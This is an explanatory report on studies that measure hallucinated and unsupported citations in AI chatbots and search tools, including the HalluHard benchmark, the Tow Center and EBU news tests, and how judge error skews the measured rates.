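Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons why search leaves so much content unsupported. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so a model may have seen only a title and a summary. Claude also cited encyclopedias and similar sources much more often, while GPT more often found research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read. That is a reasonable strategy, but it works better for general claims than for details of a particular experiment.

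The judge marks a reference as a "wrong reference" if any detail is wrong. In one case, it rejected a real physics article because the model gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. So the share of references that models made up entirely must be somewhat lower than the table suggests.

### Later turns and more reasoning

In the three fields with citations, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Each new answer builds on the whole conversation, including any earlier mistakes. Of the 166 wrong references that GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave in its first answers, 34 (20%) reappeared later, compared with 10 of 256 (4%) for Opus.

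Copying old errors is therefore only part of the explanation, at least for Opus. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. Fan and colleagues prompted the model simulating a legal user to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, which require details that a model is less likely to have learned. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, where the conversation tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function, leaving fewer opportunities for fabrication.

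Reasoning before answering helped some models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one. More effort also led to longer answers with more references. At high effort, GPT-5.2 cited 920 different sources, up from 647. At the same hallucination rate, an answer with twice as many claims contains twice as many errors.

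### Chatbots that cite the news

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested citations from eight AI search tools in a setting closer to everyday use. It published the results that March in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked the tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, then checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were right.

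Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more articles right than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often.

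Many links also failed. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the right article. Other links led to a publisher's home page or to a copy of the article on a site such as Yahoo News. A copy may support the claim, but the wrong publisher gets the credit and the visit.

The tools already had the text, so this test mainly measures whether they could find and name its source, not whether a source supports a claim. Some publishers made the test harder by blocking the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool might therefore have had no access to the article, in which case the right response was to report this. The researchers also picked excerpts that led Google to the original article within its first three results, so the test can't show how often Google would beat the tools on excerpts picked at random. They ran each query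 once, and another run could have given somewhat different results.

A larger test of news answers followed in October 2025, described in the European Broadcasting Union's report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

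The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, summarizes the main results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major errors of accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The EBU and BBC found some improvement since an earlier BBC study, although they couldn't directly compare the results from all 22 broadcasters with that study.

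The 31% is a share of whole answers, while HalluHard's rates for law, research and medicine are shares of single claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of lacking support and failures are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one unsupported claim. Real failures probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the share of affected answers lower.

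### How far to trust the rates

HalluHard's questions are deliberately hard, so its error rates don't represent ordinary use. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models made errors in only about 1% of claims, even without browsing. HalluHard asks for obscure details and requires a citation for each one. Without search, a model has to recall page numbers and the contents of a paper from its weights. It may get a legal rule right and still fail because it names the wrong case.

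In a short additional experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 brief questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models made things up more often about the real items and declined to answer more often about the invented ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item appears in the training text enough to encourage a guess but not enough for the model to get it right. This explanation is consistent with Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers.

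In a more recent analysis, reported by Petrova (2026) in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, one in nine claims (about 11%) in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, lacked support in the cited sources. HalluHard's figure for Opus with search was 30%. Easier questions could account for much of the difference, but the systems differed too.

Judges also make mistakes, both accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. In one case, the HalluHard judge accepted a trademark decision about "Fish-Fri", a phonetically spelled brand name, as support for a general rule about puns. A human annotator rejected the citation because the decision contains no such rule. In another case, the judge rejected an accurate paraphrase of a book on learning because the model had added some sample questions of its own.

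Even mistakes that fall evenly on both sides change the measured rate. Suppose the true rate is r and the judge mislabels a share e of supported and unsupported claims alike. The measured rate m is then

m = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

On research questions, the judge's verdicts on support differed from the students' in roughly 12% of cases. If the judge errs at that rate in both directions, Opus's measured rate of 29.6% with search would correspond to a true rate of about 23%, and its 84.0% without search to about 95%. The judge's errors would then make the best system look worse than it is and search look less useful. The real errors may be uneven, however, and a sample of ten answers is too small to show whether they are.

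The students' disagreements limit how precise any such rate can be. They disagreed about support for 7.5% of the claims, mainly because one wanted the claim's specific terms to appear in the source and the other accepted the same idea in different words. On legal questions, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 86% of those about support, but the reviewer already knew the judge's verdicts, which may have made agreement more likely.

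None of these tests shows how well people would do at the same task. LaMDA's developers did compare their model with crowdworkers, but Fan and colleagues' students checked claims and didn't answer the questions. A law student who had to cite a precise page for every sentence would also get some citations wrong, and without knowing that student's error rate, we can't tell from the 30% figure whether a model cites less carefully than a person.
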